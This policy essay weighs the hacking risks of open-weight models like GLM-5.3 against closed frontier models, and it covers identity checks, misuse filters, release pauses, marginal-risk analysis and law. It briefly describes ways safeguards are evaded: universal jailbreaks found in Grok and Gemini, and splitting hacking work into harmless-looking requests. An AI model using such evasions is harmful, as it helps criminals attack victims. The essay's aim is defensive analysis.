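In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the AI security researcher Saxe argues that the dispute over Mythos concerns the wrong model. An open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 lets criminals run teams of hacking agents on their own machines, where no provider can see them. Saxe is right that restricting closed models can't prevent this, but restrictions still deny attackers any capabilities that the best closed models have and GLM-5.2 lacks.

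### Identity checks and monitoring

OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models best at building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, and gives investigators someone to contact. Anthropic discovered the extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025 through monitoring. Without monitoring, providers could not stop such attacks or warn the victims.

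Lawful customers lose some privacy under these measures. A journalist, a hospital or a foreign government may not want an American company to check its identity and read its requests. The measures also fail when a criminal steals a verified customer's account, as several attackers did in 2026. Checks probably do the most good when they cover only the services with the greatest hacking ability. Few people need those services, and most of them have an employer who can vouch for them. Requiring identity checks to translate an email would inconvenience millions of people and hardly affect fraud, because small open-weight models can translate emails too.

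### Stronger safeguards and the November pause

Anthropic used safeguards to sell Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, without offering everyone its full hacking ability. The early results were good, since Anthropic reported no hacking with Fable 5 up to August. Forum users also complained that jailbreaks soon stopped working, which suggests that ordinary safeguards make misuse harder even when they don't stop a determined attacker.

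Filters also block defenders, as Hugging Face found in July, because a request to test a company's network looks much the same whether or not the company has agreed to the test. A stricter filter is likely to block more defenders unless the provider can identify legitimate security staff, so strong filters and vetted access work best together.

A provider's filters protect only its own models. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A criminal whom Claude refuses can try these models next. How far criminals lag the frontier therefore depends more on the weakest safeguards on any strong model than on the average safeguards, which is a good argument for common minimum standards.

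Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause lets Anthropic fix the filters before criminals can test them. It also delays revenue from the new models, which gives the company a reason to finish quickly.

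The pause's effect on criminals depends on what else they can use. If Anthropic's unreleased model is two months ahead of the best public model from another company, the pause can keep criminals at most two months further behind, until that company catches up. If another company's public model is just as good and its filters are no better, the pause has almost no effect on criminals. Vetted defenders might benefit more. Anthropic promises members of its October programme new models as they arrive, and if that continues during the pause, their lead will grow.

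### The case for open weights

Open-weight models have substantial benefits that none of the measures for closed models can provide. According to AISI, users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to a particular task, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Open weights also increase competition, because any hosting company can offer the same model, so customers don't have to accept one developer's prices or its view of what a model should refuse.

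Supporters also argue that the risks look larger than they are. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, say that researchers should measure marginal risk, the harm an open-weight model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and ordinary software. They propose six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
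2. Establish how large the risk already is without open-weight models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They compared earlier studies of misuse with these steps and found that most had left some out, and that the evidence was too thin to establish how much risk open-weight models added. For instance, showing that a model can explain how to make a weapon doesn't establish any marginal risk if the same explanation is in a library book.

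The argument was strong for the open-weight models of 2024, and parts of it still apply to hacking. Most criminals whose chat logs Cisco Talos examined used closed models, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria also mostly used closed ones. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers can already find many of the bugs Mythos finds without such models. An attacker who can get Claude to do the work by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces gains little from GLM-5.3.

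GLM-5.3 does help attackers whom commercial safeguards stop, because its own safeguards are weak and no provider can monitor a private copy. Ament and colleagues triggered no refusals from any provider in their Firefox work, which they had described as a security exercise. For attackers whom commercial safeguards do stop, the marginal risk from GLM-5.3 is therefore probably much higher than it was for the models Kapoor and colleagues had in mind, although no one has yet publicly linked GLM-5.3 to a serious attack.

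The baseline for marginal risk also moves with each release. If each new open-weight model adds 5% to the risk from the one before, every release looks harmless by itself, but after ten releases the risk has risen by 63%. A regulator who used marginal risk would have to compare each model with those available on a fixed date as well as with its latest competitor.

Defenders use open-weight models too. According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. Each could be right about different victims. Hugging Face has engineers who can install a large model in the middle of an attack, while a small hospital would have to wait for a security company to do it.

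### Testing, delaying and withholding weights

The main objection to releasing open weights is that it can't be undone, so the developer can do very little about a dangerous ability that the tests missed. Even someone who thinks the marginal risk is probably low may therefore want more evidence before an open-weight release than before a closed one.

An old model becomes less dangerous in some respects. GLM-5.3 will have the same abilities in 2028, but by then defenders will have used better models to check the same programs and fix the flaws it can find. This protects browsers, which update themselves, but not an old industrial controller or a cheap camera that nobody maintains, where a flaw may stay open for as long as the device is in use.

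Tests before release would provide some of the missing evidence. Semafor reports that Amodei considers open-weight models potentially riskier but thinks all powerful models should be tested. A useful test has to include a copy with its refusals removed, since criminals will make one. Testing such a copy is much better than counting how often the released version refuses. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and judged that even this copy stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

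Testing would be expensive for small developers and could favour the large companies that already have staff for it. A rule that applied only to models near the hacking frontier would avoid most of the cost, because only a few open-weight models reach that level each year. Test results may also be wrong, as Irregular's findings on memorised code suggest, and they have no effect unless the developer has decided beforehand which result would stop the release.

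Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, Axios reported. Baptista and Chen quote the view that Chinese developers' handling of open-weight risks is becoming more sophisticated. Z.ai's approach was an improvement on its release of GLM-5.2, for which it had published no safety framework. But two weeks is short compared with the months many organisations need, and the safeguards Z.ai strengthened in that time were still easy to bypass.

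A longer delay gives defenders more time only until another developer releases an equally good model. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, criminals might have had to wait for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out about ten weeks later. Defenders would have gained at most those ten weeks, assuming Kimi was at least as capable, and lawful users would have lost GLM-5.3. The extra time could be useful if defenders had a plan for it. Withholding weights permanently makes sense only if most leading developers agree to do so, or if the model is so far ahead that no rival will match it for a long time.

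As a compromise, developers could publish weights after a fixed period of closed access, perhaps three to six months, with security teams getting the model first. Researchers and businesses would still get the weights eventually, and developers would have time to monitor for misuse that the tests had missed. Developers would lose some of the publicity and goodwill that an immediate release brings, and Chinese companies that compete through openness might not accept the delay without similar restraint from their American rivals.

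### What the law requires

None of the main American, European or British rules bans publishing a model like GLM-5.3. The European Union's rules come closest to requiring safety work before publication.

| Place | Main rules | What they require for an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| US, federal | voluntary reviews by the White House | nothing specific |
| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | safety frameworks and incident reports from large frontier developers |
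| New York and Illinois | RAISE Act and SB 315, from January 2027 | similar duties, with yearly independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| European Union | AI Act | testing, risk reduction and incident reports for models with "systemic risk"; lighter duties for others |
| United Kingdom | no dedicated AI law | nothing specific |

The Next Web describes the White House framework as a voluntary review of certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. It reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models so far, even though they can't be recalled once released. The state laws make no general exception for open weights, but they apply only to very large developers. California requires companies to publish a safety framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic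 risks, but the law doesn't set a level of hacking ability above which the company must keep the weights private.

The EU's AI Act gives most open-weight developers fewer duties. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to supply the usual technical documentation, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to foreign companies that offer a model in the EU.

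The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its hacking ability. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took a little over half the European threshold and about one seventeenth of California's. The European Commission can still classify a model below its threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal would remove the official download but not the copies already on criminals' computers, so the Commission has to act before release to make much difference.

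Britain's AISI tests models, but no law requires developers to submit them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill. British law already makes it a crime to supply software believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. That law could apply to the seller of a criminal chatbot, but it would be much harder to use against the developer of a general model with many lawful uses.

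Most of the best open-weight models come from China, so Chinese rules matter at least as much as Western ones. Stanford researcher Graham Webster told reporters that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology, according to The Next Web. Western governments can set conditions a Chinese company must meet before it sells a service in their countries, but they can't easily stop it from publishing a model's weights. An agreement with China to test the strongest models before release would therefore achieve more than a stricter law in any one Western country.

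### Resilience

Better security helps whether an attacker uses a stolen Claude account, an uncensored model or no AI at all, and it doesn't depend on a foreign developer's cooperation or a correct forecast of the next model. Faster updates, two-factor login, tested backups and separating parts of a network all make familiar attacks harder, and the AI-assisted attacks of 2026 mostly used familiar methods. AISI repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to put such basic protections in place and to use AI for defence.

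Building resilience is slow and expensive, however, and much of the cost falls on people who had no part in releasing the model. A water company can't replace its control system within five months, and a small charity may have nobody to install updates. Some organisations will remain exposed for years whatever governments do. This is the best reason to combine resilience with staged access, which gives organisations a few extra months and helps most when they are already making repairs.

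Public money would probably do the most good in getting fixes written, tested and installed, where Glasswing has been slowest. Anthropic initially committed up to $100 million in model use but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Partners can use the model to write fixes as well as to find flaws, but a volunteer with 50 new reports still has to decide which are real and whether each proposed fix is safe. Paying for that person's time would help even if the next open-weight model arrived sooner than expected.
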